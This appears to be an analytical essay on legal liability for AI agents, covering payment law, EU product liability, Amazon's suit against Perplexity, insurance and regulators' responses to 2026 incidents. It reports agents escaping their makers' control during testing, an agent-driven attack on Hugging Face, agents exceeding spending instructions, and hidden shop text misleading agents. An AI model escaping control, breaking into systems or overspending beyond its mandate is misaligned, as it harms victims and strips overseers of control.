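Rules on unauthorised payments do little to protect a customer whose agent had permission to spend and chose badly. Under Regulation E, the US rule for debit cards and bank transfers, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it without authority and the customer gets no benefit. But a customer who gives a helper the card or login is liable even for payments that go beyond the helper's instructions, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting the helper's payments.

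Regulators wrote that rule with human helpers in mind, and nobody has settled exactly how it applies to software, but the likely readings lead to the same result. If an agent is like a helper, the customer gave it access, and if it is only a tool, the customer made the payment. A hijacked agent is a harder case because the customer can argue that the attacker made the payment, while the bank can reply that it came from software the customer had let into the account.

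US credit card rules are similar. They treat a purchase as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The cardholder can still dispute the bill if the goods never arrived or weren't what the shop agreed to deliver, but that doesn't help if their agent ordered the wrong thing and the shop delivered it as ordered.

In the EU, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. A customer can sometimes reclaim even an authorised payment within eight weeks if the seller started it, the authorisation left the amount open, and the amount was higher than the customer could reasonably have expected. Anna would struggle to argue that a €45 basket under her €50 grocery mandate was more than she could have expected.

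European shoppers have a better remedy in ordinary consumer law, which usually lets them return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. If an agent buys the wrong kettle, the mistake is therefore fairly easy to undo. This right doesn't cover hotel rooms and flights for fixed dates, where mistakes often cost more.

Clifford Chance gives the example of a user who sets a £200 limit and an agent that finds the product for £202. A shop that can see the limit has to decide whether to accept the order. If it accepts, someone must decide whether the user owes £202, £200 or nothing. Participants at the roundtable expected lawsuits soon, both over unauthorised payments and over agents that run up large bills while doing what their users asked, much as the agent that set out to index DN42 did.

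### Defective agents in Europe

The revised EU Product Liability Directive covers physical and digital damage from defective products, including AI and other software. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update can make software count as a new product.

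Under the directive, victims must prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that judges must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, and only people can claim, not companies.

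| What a defective agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Moves a robotic arm and injures a technician | Yes |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, for the cost of the lost data |
| Books flights for the wrong weekend | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Breaks into a company's database | No, because the victim is a company |

A maker can also defend itself by proving that it never placed the product on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), asks how this defense would apply to an AI model that escapes its maker's control. Courts might find it enough that the company didn't want the model to escape, or they might examine what the company did to prevent it. The second approach would give companies a much better incentive to prevent escapes, since hardly any company wants its models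 to escape.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made fault easier to prove in claims that product liability doesn't cover, partly by letting courts presume a link between a company's breach of duty and what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The 2026 incidents have revived the argument, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament now see gaps in the law. Without an EU rule, claims by companies and claims for purely financial loss depend mostly on contracts and national law.

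### Entering a site against its owner's wishes

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that shops in the user's Amazon account. Amazon brought the case under US and Californian anti-hacking laws and accused Perplexity of disguising the agent's activity as that of an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that a user's agent should have the same access as the user.

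In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court then temporarily paused the order.

If Amazon's argument prevails, a website's refusal to admit agents will have legal force even where its technical defences fail. That would matter most to companies like Perplexity, which have a name, an office and investors. It would do little about an ownerless agent, or a criminal's agent that already breaks the law. The ruling could also protect Amazon from competition, since Amazon could keep out agents that compare its prices with other shops' as well as reckless ones.

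### Is law missing, or only proof?

A September 2026 working paper from GLEIF, the foundation behind an international system of identity codes for companies, argues that existing rules can already allocate responsibility for what agents do, and that what is missing is practical evidence of whom an agent was acting for and with what permission. The paper proposes signed credentials for agents, which could use GLEIF's own codes, so GLEIF has an interest in this conclusion. But the paper also cites the legal scholar Chris Reed, who thinks the "responsibility gap" is still small and that contracts can settle most questions about an agent's authority.

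Several participants at the June roundtable saw agents as a new version of an old problem, and pointed out that the law had coped with automated trading. Others saw structural gaps. According to Clifford Chance, no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, and nobody has settled how to divide responsibility when different companies control the wallet, the mandate and the model. If regulators can reach only financial firms, those firms may end up paying for failures elsewhere.

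*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a "legal attribution gap" in which technical records can show that an agent existed and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to grant the permission. It argues that courts are far too slow to settle these questions case by case, and proposes a legal registry and control system that its own authors designed.

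Wagman, who founded a company in this field, points out that no rule determines who is responsible when an agent stays within its budget but ignores what the user wanted, and that better records would not fix this. The fault could lie with the user's vague instruction, the model that misread it, a seller's agent that left the user with worse terms, the platform that ranked the options or the firm that made the payment. Wagman expects private standards to handle this poorly because every company that helps write them would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

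GLEIF seems right about the simple case in which one firm's agent exceeds a written limit, since a reliable copy of the limit would resolve most of the dispute. In Wagman's example of the family holiday, everyone could agree on the records and still disagree about who should pay. Records are also of little use when an agent has no owner and they lead only to a wallet with no money in it.

One way to assign liability is to charge whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Card companies did something like this when they introduced chips. From October 2015, a US shop that couldn't read a chip card generally had to bear the loss from a counterfeit one, and Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell by more than three-quarters at shops that upgraded. A similar rule might charge an agent's developer when the agent misreads a clear instruction, and a shop when its hidden text misleads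 the agent. Card networks could make such a rule for their own members without a new law. But much card fraud moved online, where chips don't help, and careless or criminal users of agents could also move to payment systems outside the networks.

### Insurers retreat and return

Some insurers have tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions.

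Insurers probably worry most that many claims could arrive together. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim this year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the claims are independent, it will almost never face more than 25. If every customer uses the same model and the claims could only come from a single shared fault, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million, but it has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Insurers therefore have good reason to exclude or cap such losses, even if agents are quite reliable.

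Other companies see a market in insuring AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began to offer cover through Lloyd's of London for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for them. If insurers charge less to cover agents with hard spending caps, owners have a reason to set them. But insurance can make owners less careful, unless they have to pay part of each loss.

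An insurance exclusion alone doesn't stop anyone from using agents. A large company may hold back because it would have to pay for a disaster itself. By Shavell's argument, a firm with few assets may carry on uninsured because its creditors and victims would bear most of the loss.

### Enforcement after the 2026 incidents

Public authorities have moved faster than most private victims. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced an investigation of AI companies on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. Two weeks later, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security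 incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It would more often obtain an order that sets conditions on the company, then seek fines if the company breaks them.

California was the first to sue. On 16 November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI,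 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, any profits from the alleged violations, and an order to change OpenAI's practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement as one violation by each defendant for each of a million users, the total would be $5 billion. The order could matter more than either figure, since it might require better isolation or monitoring during tests.

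The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, outsiders could have learned of about a third of them at most. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas largely with public material. These are allegations, but they show why the chance of tracing in the deterrence example could be low even for a famous company, since the company's own logs may hold most of the evidence.

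A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The law generally requires that someone knowingly entered a computer without permission. OpenAI's agents may have understood what they were doing, but software can't be guilty of a crime, so the court may have to decide what OpenAI itself knew.

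### Does a test count?

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. According to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their incidents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

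In early December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The money would not go to Hugging Face or any other victim, but the threat of a fine could still encourage companies to be careful.

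The dispute is over whether the Act applies at all, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly excludes testing, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

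The Commission has other arguments. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce serious risks lasts from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The companies also used some of these models for their own work, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company only uses internally. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation. A test that was supposed to stay offline fits this definition badly, so the exclusion may not help the Commission much.

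Scannell's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the exemption, while the Commission's better fits the purpose of the Act. If Scannell is right, the rules are weakest when companies remove safeguards to see what a model can do, which is when most of the known 2026 incidents happened. Companies might also report fewer incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act required companies to report the Hugging Face incident but might not require them to report future ones.

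Even a clear win for the Commission might change little by itself. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can respond to a restriction by saying it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggests that regulators specify precautions in advance, such as keeping a model off the internet until its developer has dealt with a safety problem.

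### Has liability slowed agents down?

There is little evidence that legal uncertainty has slowed adoption. Clifford Chance calls unclear regulation a "practical brake" on institutions' adoption of agent payments, but this comes from a discussion rather than a measurement, and participants also mentioned weak demand, high running costs and competing technical standards. Consumer products have spread despite the unsettled law. Meta's Muse, for example, reached 10 million users in six weeks.

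Fear of liability may partly explain some precautions. For example, ChatGPT Wallet requires approvals, which give OpenAI evidence it could use in a dispute. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced more isolated tests and tighter limits on internet access, but it did so weeks before California opened its investigation. Embarrassment and the wish to prevent another attack could explain those changes equally well.

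Small aircraft offer better evidence that liability can slow an industry. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. It resumed after a 1994 law barred most suits over planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later found that a plane's accident risk fell once its maker was no longer liable, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. So protecting manufacturers can increase both production and safety, at least when users control most of the risk. Pilots can inspect a plane and stay on the ground in bad weather. People who use an AI agent can set a spending cap, but they can't inspect or retrain the model, so the same protection for AI developers might make agents less safe.

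Clearer rules would probably make honest agents more common. Wagman points out that insurers can price a risk once it is clear who bears it, and banks that now hesitate could then go ahead. If the rules halved the average harm per task but tripled the number of tasks, total harm would rise by 50%. That might still be worthwhile if the extra tasks were useful and most of the harm consisted of refundable purchases.

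The effect also depends on who has to pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that holding deployers liable even when they aren't at fault (strict liability) could discourage them from using agents at all if they couldn't practically manage or insure the risk. A rule that placed nearly every loss on users would let developers expand quickly with little reason to fix their mistakes. Neither rule would directly deter an agent that has no owner. Holding hosting companies liable when they rent servers to customers they haven't identified could make such agents harder to sustain, but it would also end some of the account-free services that honest agents have just begun to use.
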